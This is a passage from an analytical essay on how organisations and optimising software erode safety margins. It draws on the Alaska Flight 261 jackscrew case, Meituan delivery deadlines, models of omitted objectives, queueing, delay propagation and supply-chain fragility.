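The two accounts agree on the pressure behind the neglect. Goglia wrote that Alaska had expanded rapidly in pursuit of profit, and that keeping aircraft on schedule had strained its maintenance facilities. The FAA was also short of inspectors, and eleven weeks before the crash one of its supervisors in Seattle warned in a memorandum that the shortage was raising the risk of accidents at Alaska. So at least one person inside the protective system had seen part of the danger, which Dekker's theory would not lead one to expect.

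### The case against the theory

Dekker's method has the same hindsight problem he criticises in accident investigators, who label as deficiencies things that looked unremarkable beforehand. He starts with a crash and searches the records for relaxed limits, which almost any organisation's records contain. The FAA's retrospective on the accident, *Alaska Airlines Flight 261, N963AS*, describes changing maintenance intervals to suit an airline's operations as normal industry practice. Much of this is sensible, because intervals for a new aircraft start out cautious and airlines lengthen them as they learn how the parts wear. Perrow's objection applies here too, since Dekker leaves out the airlines that relaxed their limits and had no crash.

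The theory is also flexible enough to fit almost any history. If limits loosen, the organisation may be drifting whether or not an accident follows. A tightened limit should count against the theory, but in his account of Alaska, Dekker presents the one clear tightening, in 1987, as another step toward disaster. He probably misread the schedule, but the mistake was easy to miss because it fitted his account of drift.

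Inspections after the crash provided some of the missing comparisons. In February 2000 the FAA ordered airlines to inspect the jackscrews on more than 1,100 American aircraft of related types, and the airlines found reportable problems on 22. *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska*, a Seattle Times article from that month, compares the results with each airline's greasing schedule.

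| Airline | Greasing interval (flight hours) | Aircraft of these types | Aircraft with problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airborne Express | 500 | 73 | 0 |
| Hawaiian | 1,000 | 15 | 3 |
| Alaska | 2,500 | 34 | 6 |
| US Airways | 2,500 | 62 | 0 |

The newspaper concluded that longer intervals did not necessarily go with more wear. Alaska and US Airways had the same interval but very different results. If the six faulty aircraft had been distributed at random among the two airlines' 96 aircraft, the chance of all six being Alaska's would have been about 1 in 690, so something other than the schedule must have differed between the airlines.

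Other data point the same way. In the manufacturer's 1991 survey of airlines, DC-9 operators greased every 1,329 hours on average and reported slightly less wear than MD-80 operators, who greased every 804. Hawaiian's worst jackscrew wore about fifteen times faster than expected, despite frequent greasing and a wear check every 3,000 hours, because grit from blasting work had got into the grease. The FAA retrospective also notes that a grease passage in the nut from Flight 261 was blocked. More frequent greasing might have done little good if the grease could not get through, although it would have given mechanics more chances to notice the blockage.

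None of these comparisons is precise, because the wear check was unreliable. When the NTSB compared successive readings from the same aircraft, the correlation was only 0.55 between the first and second and 0.42 between the second and third. Since a jackscrew should hardly wear between checks, most of the variation must have come from measurement error.

### What can be said in reply

The fleet results are weaker evidence against the theory than they first appear. A long greasing interval does not itself wear out a nut as long as the grease lasts, but it removes the time to make up for a missed greasing. US Airways may have had as little slack as Alaska, but it could have used the same schedule safely for years without needing any if its mechanics greased every jackscrew properly. Alaska did need the slack, since the NTSB found signs of missed or inadequate greasing on three of its aircraft,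 including the one that crashed.

This defence makes the theory harder to test, because if lost slack does harm only when something else goes wrong, comparing greasing intervals with jackscrew wear can neither confirm nor refute it. To test it properly, researchers would have to check whether a missed greasing does more damage where intervals are long. They would need a record of missed greasings at every airline, including those with no worn jackscrews.

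Two studies of American firms avoid the hindsight problem because the researchers did not choose cases by whether an accident had happened. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (2017), Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel used injury records from individual workplaces and grouped the firms by how their profits compared with stock analysts' forecasts. Firms that met or only just beat the forecast had injury rates roughly 5 to 15 per cent higher than firms that missed it or beat it comfortably. They also showed signs of heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which can include training and maintenance.

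Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw, in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), found that injury rates rose with firms' debt and after unexpected losses of cash, and fell after unexpected gains. Their design comes closer to measuring pressure first and harm later, because the change in cash comes from outside the workplace. Caskey and Ozel have to infer pressure from how the same year's profits compared with forecasts, and a firm that narrowly missed its forecast may have pushed its staff just as hard as one that met it.

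The two studies are good evidence that financial pressure makes work more dangerous. They are much weaker evidence of drift, because neither tracks a limit as it loosens over several years. Most of the injuries they count are also everyday ones, such as falls and strains, which may be a poor guide to the risk of a major accident. The record of nuclear accidents shows that typical losses can shrink while the worst ones grow.

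### What automated operations would have to log

To test drift directly, researchers would choose organisations before anyone knew which would have accidents, then track changes to their limits over time. At Alaska Airlines in the 1990s, this would have meant years of work with paper task cards. In an automated operation, the software already holds most of the limits and can record every change to them.

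The log would need to record each limit's original value and the reason for it, so that reviewers could compare a proposed change with that value as well as with last year's. Alaska's greasing interval rose by 20 per cent in 1991, by a third in 1994 and by 59 per cent in 1996, and each step seems far smaller than the fivefold increase since 1987. At the parcel depot, the log would show that sorting was meant to end at five, even if 5:45 has become normal. The same applies to any accuracy score that an AI agent must reach before it may work alone.

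Operators should log limits in units of use as well as in calendar time. If a depot services its belt every three months and the belt starts carrying a third more parcels, the service interval measured in parcels grows by a third, even though the schedule hasn't changed.

Readings within the permitted range belong in the log too. After Flight 261, the NTSB recommended that airlines permanently track the play in every jackscrew by serial number, calculate how fast each one was wearing, and investigate unusual trends. For software, the equivalent might be how long each queue took to clear, including on nights when every van left on time. Somebody also has to check that the readings are repeatable, since a long record of unreliable measurements would be mostly noise.

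Missed tasks and overruled warnings are just as important. In 1997 the crossed-out plan to replace the jackscrew stayed on a work card, and no procedure required anyone to watch that aircraft more closely afterwards. Scheduling software could record each skipped check and dismissed alert, along with the reason given.

Limits that guard against the same failure should be listed together. Anyone approving a longer greasing interval in July 1996 would then have seen that the interval between wear checks had been extended in April. The NTSB also asked that intervals include a margin for missed or badly done work, so reviewers can track how many times in a row a task can be missed or done badly before harm becomes possible.

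Researchers could use the log to test Dekker's theory, as well as to warn of accidents, only if it included sites that never had an accident, limits that somebody tightened, and the cost targets in force at the time. They could then compare how much damage followed a missed task at sites with relaxed limits and at sites without them. If the damage was about the same at both, Dekker's theory would be wrong about those operations.

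## How optimising software removes slack

A change log can show when an automated operation loosened a limit, but not why its software tends to loosen limits. Some of the reasons are mathematical and apply to any thorough optimiser, while others depend on where the software gets its data and who bears the consequences when a plan fails.

### Slack that the objective leaves out

The depot's software has one target, cost per parcel, and a spare sorter enters that figure only as a wage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model an objective that omits things its owner cares about. The owner values L attributes of the world, the objective contains only J of them, and limited resources force trade-offs among all L. They prove that if the optimisation settles at all, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still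 above its minimum, the software could lower it slightly, put the freed resources into something the objective counts, and score higher, so the optimisation would not have settled.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, but include only the first two in the objective. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose that the site starts strong on diversity and well-being, and none of the four can fall below zero.

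| Stage | Two counted attributes | Two omitted attributes | Objective's score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score rises throughout, while the total value peaks midway and ends lower than it began. The same could happen at an overstocked depot. The first cuts would be real improvements, so a manager who reviewed the software after three months might be right to be pleased with it, but the objective does not specify when the cuts should stop.

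Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which the loss has no limit. One is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Slack doesn't quite meet this condition, because a depot can't hold fewer than zero spare sorters. Its loss is therefore limited to the harm from running with no spares, which is modest for labels but could be very large for the only scanner.

The theorem also assumes that the software optimises completely. Real scheduling programs often stop at a good enough answer, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the result among several arguments for limiting how hard a system optimises. Many programs also penalise late orders or overtime, which gives slack some indirect value, but only for preventing the kinds of problems that someone has assigned a penalty.

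### Plans that sit on a limit

Software plans within limits, such as the capacity of a belt or the length of a shift. If every extra parcel adds profit, the most profitable plan reaches at least one of those limits, because otherwise it could include more parcels. So if a planner enters a belt capacity of 1,200 parcels an hour, the software will plan for 1,200. If worn rollers have reduced the true capacity to 1,140, the belt falls behind by 60 parcels an hour, or 480 over an eight-hour night. At the manager's old rate of 900, the belt would have kept up despite the same mistake.

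The chance of such a mistake grows with the number of limits the plan reaches. If an estimated limit is as likely to be too high as too low, a plan that runs exactly at the estimate will break the true limit half the time. A plan that runs exactly at ten such estimates, with independent errors, will break at least one true limit 99.9 per cent of the time. Software that looks for spare capacity will also tend to send work to sites whose capacity someone has overestimated.

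Cook and Rasmussen observed that people settle close to the marginal boundary over time. An optimiser can put the operating point on that boundary with its first plan. If someone has drawn the boundary in the wrong place, the operation can be at risk of an accident without years of drift.

Moran, Pijpers and colleagues (2023), in *Critical fragility in socio-technical systems*, argue that the best solutions to heavily constrained problems often lie "at the edge of a cliff", where a slight change in conditions makes them poor or impossible. For example, a railway that wants to run more trains with the same staff may have the crew of an arriving train take out the next departure, but then a late arrival can delay that departure too. Physicists have made the claim precise for very large spin glasses, which are idealised magnets with many conflicting forces, but it remains an analogy for timetables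 and supply chains. The same theory suggests that these problems tend to have many very different solutions that score almost equally well. A planner who compared a few of them might find one that has more slack and scores nearly as well as the best.

### Better forecasts and smaller reserves

Even a firm that values its reserves will shrink them when its forecasts improve. The usual formula for safety stock, the stock a firm keeps against unexpected demand, is

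safety stock = z × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of demand around the forecast and z sets the level of protection. If demand follows a bell curve around the forecast, z = 1.96 gives enough stock in 97.5 per cent of periods. Suppose that new software halves the standard deviation, and that a surge of 35 units then arrives which no forecast predicted.

| | Before the improvement | After the improvement |
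|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 20 units | 10 units |
| Safety stock | 39 units | 20 units |
| Result of the surge | 4 units left over | 15 units short |
| Chance of such a surge, according to the bell curve | 1 in 25 | 1 in 4,300 |

The firm still has enough stock in 97.5 per cent of ordinary periods, so its service figures look the same as before. The formula is misleading in the last row. The software now predicts ordinary demand better, but that does not make a surge caused by, for example, a fire at a competitor's warehouse any less likely.

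Adding the surges to the data barely raises the safety stock. A surge of 35 units every 200 periods raises the standard deviation from 10 to about 10.3 and the safety stock by less than one unit. The standard deviation mostly describes ordinary days, so it is a poor guide to how much stock a firm needs on rare ones.

A firm doesn't have to use the improvement to cut its reserve. If it kept all 39 units, ordinary demand would exhaust them about once in 20,000 periods instead of once in 40, and the surge would do no harm. Rasmussen expected people to use better brakes or radar to work closer to the limit, and a firm that cuts its reserve makes the same choice. But when software recalculates the reserve every night from the latest forecast errors, the firm may make that choice without anyone noticing.

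### Delivery deadlines and riders' shortcuts

Some scheduling software bases its forecasts on the past work of the people it schedules. The Chinese food-delivery platforms Meituan and Ele.me give each order a deadline, and for years they cut the pay of riders who missed it. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published a six-month investigation of this system, which the collective Chuang (2020) translated into English. A former Meituan station manager told the magazine that the longest time allowed for a three-kilometre delivery was 60 minutes in 2016, 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. Across the industry, the average delivery time fell by ten minutes between 2016 and 2019.

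Riders kept up partly by breaking traffic laws. One in Shanghai estimated that riding against the traffic saved him five minutes on each delivery. Another thought that obeying every law would halve his deliveries. Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called these violations an "inverse algorithm" and pointed out that the riders' own data helped to push them faster. Caixin's *Driven by Algorithms, Food Giants’ Delivery Riders Win Small Reprieve* (2020) describes a vicious cycle in which riders race to meet a target and then find it reduced.

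A hypothetical trip illustrates the loop. Suppose it takes 35 minutes within the law and 30 if the rider goes part of the way against the traffic. At first the shortcut leaves the rider five minutes to spare. If the software learns only from arrival times, it sets the next deadline at 30 minutes. The shortcut then leaves no spare time, a rider who obeys the law is late, and anyone who wants a few spare minutes has to run a red light as well.

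The companies refused to discuss their algorithms with *Renwu*, so it is unclear how much of the actual shortening came from this loop. The station manager remembered the reductions as three separate notices from Meituan, which sounds more like a series of management decisions than continuous learning. Better routes and more orders in each neighbourhood can also shorten trips without anyone breaking the law.

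People also removed some of the slack. At the same manager's station, the software stopped assigning orders once a rider had 12, but in heavy rain a supervisor could add more by hand, up to about 26. After 2018, the station could no longer ask Meituan to limit incoming orders.

According to Caixin, parcel and food couriers in Shanghai had 325 road accidents in the first half of 2019, with five deaths and 324 injuries. Without the number of trips, these figures can't show whether riding became more dangerous as deadlines shrank, let alone whether the deadlines were the cause.

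The magazine's report caused a public outcry (Carnegie Endowment, 2022), and both platforms responded at once. Meituan promised an eight-minute "buffer", according to Sixth Tone. Ele.me added a button that let customers offer five or ten extra minutes, which many people saw as shifting the responsibility to customers. A year later, Meituan publicly explained part of how it set its deadlines, as reported in Caixin's *Meituan Offers Glimpse Into How Takeout Delivery Times Are Set* (2021).

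Larger changes came later. By 2025 Meituan had replaced fines for lateness with a points system nationwide (云飞, *美团推进算法治理优化*, 2026). It also logs riders out after 12 hours of work. Government guidelines published in April 2026 require platforms to consult unions and workers' representatives when they adjust delivery-time estimates (Xinhua, *From algorithms to social protection*, 2026). In *From deadlines to rest stops* (Xinhua, 2026), one rider reports getting about 50 minutes during heavy rain for orders that normally allow 30.

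In July 2026 Meituan and the traffic police in Suzhou began to pause the delivery clock for riders waiting at red lights, starting with 1,100 junctions. The state broadcaster's report on the trial, 央视新闻's *缓解骑手“时间焦虑” 外卖“红灯停表”试点满月成效显著* (2026), says the old deadlines already included an average wait at lights. A rider who met one red light after another still had to make up the extra time. The new system measures each wait and adds it to the deadline of every order the rider is carrying. On one order it added two minutes and nine seconds.

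The early evidence is encouraging but weak. According to 紫牛新闻's *美团骑手恳谈会在苏州举办* (2026), the manager of one Suzhou station said red-light running there had fallen by 20.9 per cent from the previous month. He gave the figure at a Meituan event and offered none for a comparison station. The feature also works only while the app's navigation is on, and experienced riders often leave navigation off because they know the way.

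Suzhou's riders were still having many accidents nearly six years after Meituan promised its buffer. In the first half of 2026, before the trial began, police recorded 65,300 traffic violations and more than 6,800 accidents among the city's roughly 65,000 to 70,000 riders, or about one accident for every ten riders.

### Losses that fall on someone else

A platform that shortens its deadlines gains customers, while the riders and the people they run into suffer most of the harm from crashes. Caixin reports that in 2017 both companies began to outsource their riders to labour contractors, which reduced the companies' liability. Riders were Meituan's largest expense in 2019, at 41 billion yuan, or about three-quarters of its food-delivery revenue.

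A platform that lengthened its deadlines alone could lose business to faster rivals, a danger that 央视新闻 raises in its report on the Suzhou trial. Regulators tried to remove this risk by getting rivals to act together. 央视新闻's *从比速度转向比质量 外卖平台如何破解“内卷式”竞争* (2026) describes a meeting in August at which three competing platforms agreed to pause delivery timers at red lights in Beijing and to allow more time in bad weather. By 10 November, 18 large platforms in delivery, ride-hailing and freight had signed agreements on work rules and algorithms that covered more than 25 million workers, according to 新华社's *超2500万人受益！平台劳动规则变了* (2026).

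Supply chains have the same problem, because a firm that economises on reliability also lets down its customers' customers. Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2020), in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*, model a network in which each firm needs m different inputs and has n possible suppliers for each. A supply link works with probability x, and a supplier is itself able to produce with probability r. The firm can produce if it has at least one working source for every input, which happens with probability

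(1 − (1 − xr)^n)^m

Its suppliers depend on their own suppliers in the same way, so the formula applies again at each stage of the chain. With two inputs and two suppliers for each, it gives these results:

| Reliability of each link | Firms able to produce after 10 stages | Firms able to produce in a very long chain |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 97% |
| 85% | 87% | 86% |
| 80% | 42% | 0% |

Even in a chain of ten stages, the first five-point drop in reliability cuts production by about a tenth, and the second halves what remains. In a very long chain, 79 per cent of firms can still produce when reliability is about 84.4 per cent, but production collapses just below that level.

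Firms can make their links more reliable by spending money on better contracts or on finding extra suppliers. Elliott and colleagues prove that a planner who cared about total output would never leave the network near the threshold, because a little more spending there brings an enormous gain. Each firm considers only its own profit. It has some reason to invest, because it earns nothing when it can't produce, but most of the benefit of a more reliable network goes to others. For a range of costs and productivity levels, the firms' separate choices leave the network exactly at the threshold. The network can then withstand a fire at one factory or a strike at another, but a small decline in the reliability of every link at once, such as tighter credit might cause, can make it collapse.

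The model assumes a very large number of small firms and links that fail independently, so its percentages don't describe any real industry. Bouchaud (2026), in *Non-Equilibrium Economics*, reviews a related model in which competition leads firms to trim their stocks toward a point where shortages spread, and he concedes that such models have no "smoking gun" in the data. None of these models depends on software. A cautious purchasing manager who overestimates the firm's own risk may hold more stock than profit alone would justify, which also protects the firm's customers. Software that calculates the firm's most profitable stock level more exactly would remove this accidental benefit.

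### Whether software differs from lean management

Firms were cutting buffers long before they had optimising software. Moran and colleagues cite Toyota's just-in-time system, in which parts arrive as the factory needs them, as a celebrated efficiency gain that leaves a factory vulnerable when one irreplaceable part is late. Software could differ from earlier methods in how fast it cuts buffers, how much it can reach, and how similar it makes separate operations.

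The evidence that software removes slack quickly is mixed. Meituan's time limit for three-kilometre deliveries fell about once a year, and determined managers could have cut it that often without software. Software can also restore slack quickly, as it did when it extended delivery windows by 20 minutes in the rain.

A clearer difference is that software can find and remove two minutes from each of millions of trips, which no manager could do. Lean managers looked for stock they could see on a factory floor. Meituan had studied how quickly riders get up and down in tall buildings, according to the head of its delivery algorithm team. In 2019, an Ele.me rider in Beijing noticed that the time allowed for a two-kilometre delivery, which had never been less than 32 minutes, had fallen to 30. Riders needed those two minutes for slow lifts and late kitchens, which the software predicted badly.

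Software also makes operations more alike. In early 2020 Meituan had about two-thirds of the Chinese market and nearly three million riders, so a mistake in its estimates could affect most of the country's deliveries at once. Sharing reserves has a similar effect. Suppose the forecast errors at each of four depots have a standard deviation of 10 units. Separately, the depots need reserves of 20 each, or 80 in all. If software lets them share one reserve, they need only 39, because independent errors partly cancel out. If one depot has a surge of 35 units, the shared reserve covers it, while the depot's own reserve would be 15 short. But if all four depots have that surge together, the shared reserve is 101 units short, compared with 60 for the separate ones.

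It is harder to establish how much slack software has removed, because most of the available figures come from the companies themselves. Meituan's engineers wrote in 2017 that better dispatching let four riders do the work of five. That is a large cut in staff, but it may not have reduced slack. The four riders could have as much spare time as before if the software found shorter routes, but they would have less if it filled the gaps between their orders.

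According to 云飞, Meituan reported in June 2026 that riders' waits at restaurants in a trial had fallen by 18 per cent in a year. Shorter waits leave riders more time on the road, unless the software shortens the deadline to match. Neither this figure nor the earlier one measures slack directly, and nor do the HCA nurses' accounts, so the claim that software cuts slack further than managers did still rests more on these mechanisms than on measured results.

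### Writing the margin into the program

Planners can stop software from removing slack by making the slack a constraint, for example by requiring the program to roster two spare sorters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this works in their model if the software holds every attribute omitted from its score at its current level, because any gain in the score is then a real gain. But the list of omitted attributes is long and partly unknown. A rule that protects the depot's stock does not protect its spare hour, and makes the software more likely to cut that hour instead.

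They also consider revising the objective at regular intervals, so that it always contains whatever matters most at the time. This too guarantees improvement, as long as the software wastes no resources and changes things slowly compared with the time between reviews. A depot that reviews its targets once a year but reschedules every night would probably fail the second condition.

Robust optimisation is a more systematic method. The planner gives the software a range of possible conditions instead of a single forecast, and the software looks for the best plan that works throughout the range. Suppose each of the depot's shippers normally sends 100 parcels an hour but sometimes sends 120, and the belt can sort 1,200.

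| Plan | Shippers accepted | Surges the belt can handle | Income given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single forecast | 12 | None | None |
| Limited protection | 11 | Any 5 at once | 8% |
| Full protection | 10 | All 10 at once | 17% |

If each shipper has a surge on one night in ten, independently of the others, the belt is overloaded on 72 per cent of nights under the first plan and about one night in 3,400 under the second. Turning away one shipper prevents nearly all the overloads, so turning away a second would give up as much business for very little extra protection.

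That comparison depends on the surges being independent. Before a public holiday all the shippers may be busy together, and a belt serving 11 of them would then fall behind by 120 parcels an hour. Only the most expensive plan covers this case, and even that plan fails if a shipper sends 130. A robust plan still operates at a limit, which is now the edge of the range the planner declared. A mistake has to be larger before it does harm, but the planner still has to judge how bad conditions can get.

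Bouchaud recommends that operators and regulators include an explicit measure of robustness in whatever they optimise, and he accepts that this will raise costs in normal times. In his inventory model, having enough alternative suppliers can remove the fragile region entirely. Keeping the margin may be harder, because it can creep after a quiet spell like any marginal boundary. At the depot, the manager turns down the twelfth shipper's fee every night, and a rival with the same software and a narrower range can accept it. A minimum reserve required of every firm would remove that disadvantage.

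## What a small disturbance does when slack is thin

How much reserve an operation needs depends on whether a delay clears within the hour or passes from job to job and grows. Which of these happens depends largely on utilisation, the share of available capacity in use. The effect of utilisation is easiest to see in a single queue.

### A single queue

Suppose that trucks arrive at random at a depot with one unloading dock, which works day and night. Unloading takes 15 minutes on average but varies a lot from truck to truck. In the standard model of such a queue, the average time a truck spends at the depot, including its own unloading, is

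unloading time / (1 − utilisation)

| Utilisation | Average time, in unloading times | Average time at the depot | Time for a disturbance to fade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 1 hour 15 minutes | About 1 day |
| 90% | 10 | 2 hours 30 minutes | About 4 days |
| 95% | 20 | 5 hours | About 16 days |

Trucks have to wait even though the dock is sometimes idle, because unused time in a quiet morning can't be saved for a busy afternoon. Each time the idle share halves, the average time doubles. Going from 80 to 90 per cent busy lets the dock unload an eighth more trucks, but going from 90 to 95 per cent adds only an eighteenth for the same doubling. The last column is a rough measure of how long the queue takes to return to normal after an unusual event, such as an hour's stoppage. That time about quadruples with each halving of the idle share.

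The average time rises steeply but smoothly with utilisation, and below 100 per cent the queue always settles down eventually, so the formula gives no threshold between safe and dangerous utilisation. Delay also depends on the number of docks and how much unloading times vary. If two docks share one queue at 90 per cent, a truck spends an average of 5.3 unloading times at the depot instead of 10. If every truck took exactly 15 minutes to unload, a dock at 95 per cent would keep trucks about as long as the original dock did at 90. Software that makes work more regular therefore creates slack, although a manager can use it up by accepting more trucks.

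A long wait is also far from being an accident. The formula describes a single dock that nothing else depends on, so it can't show whether trouble there would spread.

### Delays that combine

Most jobs need several things at once and can't start until the last one is ready, as when a train waits for an incoming crew. In software, when several programs work on parts of one request in parallel, the combined answer has to wait for the slowest, according to *A Survey of Timing Variability in Microservice-Based Software-Defined Vehicles* (2026).

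Airlines schedule more time on the ground than an aircraft needs, so one that arrives late can still leave on time. If the delay is longer than this buffer, only the excess passes to the next flight, as *Integrating Delay-Absorption Capability into Flight Departure Delay Prediction* (2025) explains.

Moran, Romeijnders and colleagues (2023), in *Timeliness criticality in complex systems*, combine these two features in a simple model. Work proceeds in rounds, and each job needs K inputs from the round before, chosen at random. To find a job's delay:

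1. Take the largest delay among its K inputs.
2. Subtract the buffer, B. If the result is negative, count it as zero.
3. Add a fresh random delay for whatever goes wrong with the job itself.

Time is measured in units of the average fresh delay, so if jobs lose two minutes each on average, a buffer of 3 is six minutes. Suppose a job has a buffer of 3 and two inputs, which are late by 1.2 and 4.1 units. The buffer reduces the larger delay to 1.1, and a fresh delay of 0.8 then makes the job 1.9 units late, which is still less than the delay of its later input.

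To see whether delays die out in the long run, consider how common long ones are. If the situation is steady, the chance that a delay exceeds x falls off as e^(−αx), where a larger α means that long delays are rarer. One round of work changes that chance in three ways:

- Having K inputs multiplies it by about K, since any of them could be the late one.
- Subtracting the buffer multiplies it by e^(−αB).
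- Adding fresh delays multiplies it by 1/(1 − α), when these follow an exponential distribution, in which long delays are much rarer than short ones.

The situation can stay steady only if these effects cancel out:

K × e^(−αB) / (1 − α) = 1

When B is large, some value of α satisfies this equation. As B shrinks, there comes a point below which no value does. That point is the critical buffer, Bc, and a little calculus gives

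Bc × e^(1 − Bc) = 1/K

This equation has two solutions when K is above 1, and the critical buffer, Bc, is the larger one. If the buffer B is smaller than Bc, the average delay grows by Bc − B in every round, without limit.

| Inputs per job | Critical buffer | Average delay after 100 rounds with a buffer of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | Stays small |
| 2 | 2.68 | Stays small |
| 3 | 3.29 | 29 |
| 5 | 3.99 | 99 |
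| 10 | 4.89 | 189 |

With two inputs per job, a buffer of 3 absorbs the delays. Cutting the buffer by a sixth, to 2.5, lets them grow by about 0.18 per round, or 18 units after 100 rounds.

The same thing can happen even if no one changes the buffer. A delivery van might need only its parcels and its driver. If the depot switches to electric vans and automates its planning, the van may also need a charged battery, a finished route and an automatic check of its load. With five inputs, a buffer of 3 is no longer enough. The buffer needs only a fairly small increase, because the critical buffer grows slowly with the number of inputs, but someone has to notice that the increase is needed.

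The critical buffer, above which delays die out, is much larger than common sense would suggest. With one input per job, the model is a queue with regular arrivals, and the buffer only has to exceed the average fresh delay. With two inputs it has to exceed about 2.7 times that average, and with five, about 4 times. With two inputs, delays would therefore grow by 0.68 times the average fresh delay per round even if a planner allowed a buffer of twice that average.

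The reason is that a job's delay depends on the worst of all the chains of earlier jobs that lead to it. With two inputs per job, there are 1,024 chains after ten rounds. Without buffers, a typical chain accumulates one unit of delay per round, but the worst chain accumulates about 2.68 units per round over many rounds. Moran and colleagues point out that the critical buffer equals this worst-case rate, because a buffer has to remove the delay that would otherwise build up each round.

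The exact values hold only for an infinitely large network. In a simulation with 10,000 components and five inputs each, the critical buffer was 3.67 instead of 3.99. Moran and colleagues wanted to try the model on real production networks, but detailed data on firms and their stocks are hard to obtain. Instead, they used records of who met whom in a high school and an office, treating each meeting as a job and each person as an input.

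Both had a critical buffer, at a lower value than in comparable artificial networks. Delays also grew very slowly when the buffer was just below that value. Halving the shortfall in the buffer halves the growth of delays in the artificial network, but cut it by more than 80 per cent on these records. An operation with a similarly irregular pattern of work would get more warning before delays grew out of control, although pupils in a corridor are only a rough approximation of a supply chain.

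The model also makes all buffers the same size and leaves out everything people do about delays, such as rerouting jobs, working faster or cancelling work. Many operations start afresh each morning, which stops delays from building up for 100 rounds. With two inputs and a buffer of 2.5, ten rounds would add less than two units of delay. An operation that runs day and night has no such break unless someone schedules one.

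One day in February 2012, the Dutch railways behaved much like the model does when its buffer is too small. Overnight winter weather caused scattered delays early in the morning. In *Critical fragility in socio-technical systems*, Moran and colleagues describe how these delays worsened through the day until the operator lost its overview and a significant part of the network shut down. The model doesn't include the loss of overview, which was a human failure, so the day is weak evidence for the model.

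### Why the trigger does not determine the size

If the buffer is only slightly above its critical size, delays still die out, but this may take a very long time. Moran and colleagues use the term "avalanche" for a period when the average delay exceeds the buffer. Near the critical buffer size, they find avalanches of every size, and an avalanche's size is unrelated to the size of the disturbance that started it.

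A sandpile shows how this is possible. Bouchaud (2024), in *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance*, supposes that each rolling grain dislodges R others on average. If R is below 1, the average avalanche contains

1 / (1 − R)

grains, which is 5 when R is 0.8, 10 when it is 0.9 and 20 when it is 0.95. These are the same numbers as for the truck queue, because the arithmetic is the same. While the dock unloads one truck, others arrive, and at 95 per cent utilisation the average number of new arrivals is 0.95.

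Every avalanche in this model begins with a single grain, so its size depends on how many others each grain happens to dislodge, not on the trigger. If that number follows a Poisson distribution with an average, R, of 0.95, about four in ten avalanches stop at the first grain. When R reaches 1, avalanches at least 100 times as large are only ten times rarer, and the average size is infinite.

The delay model behaves similarly. When buffers are near the critical size, they remove about as much delay in each round as chance events add, so the average delay wanders like a random walk. A large initial delay raises the starting point a little, but over hundreds of rounds later events matter far more. An investigator looking for a cause in proportion to the damage might find only a two-minute delay much like thousands of others.

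However, the longest avalanches occur only very close to the critical buffer. In one simulation by Moran and colleagues, an avalanche lasted 24,582 rounds, but the buffer was within 0.2 per cent of its critical size. Their results imply that the average avalanche would be about fifty times smaller with a buffer ten times as far from the critical size, if the same rule holds that far out. If so, a buffer a few per cent larger would prevent most of the damage. The size of the trigger also matters when a snowstorm delays hundreds of trains at once.

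### Shortages in a production network

Inventory works much like spare time in a schedule, since it lets a firm keep working while a delivery is late. *Resilient-to-Fragile Transition and Excess Volatility in Supply Chain Networks* (Martin, Moran and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when firms hold too little of it. Each firm in the model makes one product from several inputs that have no substitutes, so the scarcest input limits its output. Each firm's productivity also varies at random, independently of the others.

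A single number, κ, sets the stock level for every firm. At κ = 0, a firm orders only what it needs for the next period. At κ = 2, it aims to hold enough stock to operate for two more periods without deliveries, although some of it perishes in the meantime.

A shortage can spread when a firm has a bad period and produces less than its customers have ordered. The firm divides what it has among them in proportion to their orders. Customers with enough stock carry on as normal, but those with too little cut their own output, which leaves their customers short in turn. Firms also lower their production targets when inputs are scarce, so the shortage can outlast the bad period that caused it. In the worst case, output falls to almost nothing everywhere and never recovers.

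Martin and colleagues find a critical stock level for each size of productivity shock. A large economy keeps running if its stocks are above that level but almost certainly collapses eventually if they are below it, even though each shock hits only one firm.

On the safe side of the boundary, an observer would see total output vary more and more as the shocks approach the largest size that the stocks can handle. Halving the remaining distance raises this volatility by about 40 per cent in the main version of the model, and roughly fourfold in a version where goods perish almost at once. In principle, the volatility has no upper limit.

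On the unsafe side, the collapse may take a long time. In the version with highly perishable goods, the approximate number of periods before it comes is

critical shock size / (actual shock size − critical shock size)

If shocks are 10 per cent larger than the stocks can handle, the economy lasts about 10 periods, and if they are 1 per cent larger, it lasts about 100. A purchasing manager could spend years in such an economy and see no sign that stocks were too low.

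The disturbances in this model are small only in that each affects a single firm. In the main simulations, with κ at 2.6, the economy can survive shocks with a standard deviation of up to about 0.78 on a logarithmic scale. At that limit, a firm's productivity falls below 46 per cent of its usual value in about one period in six. A real firm with that record would already be in serious trouble. When goods perish almost at once, the limit can be much lower, with productivity falling by about a quarter or more equally often, so the model is more worrying for fresh food than for steel.

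More stock is not always safer. Part of it perishes, so the economy has to produce more to maintain it, and no amount of stock prevents a collapse if the shock is large enough. Large stock targets also exaggerate orders, because a firm that plans to make one more unit has to order inputs for that unit and for the extra reserve. In the main simulations, the economy is sure to withstand a small disturbance that affects all firms equally only if κ is between 1.1 and 5. Above that range, output may swing up and down indefinitely.

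Switching suppliers can remove the danger altogether. Suppose that a firm has M possible suppliers for each of its K inputs and always buys from the one with the highest output. Each supplier has an even chance of a worse period than the last, so the chance that all M do is 1 in 2^M. The fragile region disappears when M exceeds

log K / log 2

which means that, in a typical period, every input has at least one supplier that is not doing worse. With ten inputs the threshold is 3.3, so a firm needs four suppliers for each. The protection is weaker than this may sound. With four suppliers, there is still a 48 per cent chance in any period that some input has only worsening suppliers, and the firm's stock has to cover the gap. With three suppliers the chance is 74 per cent.

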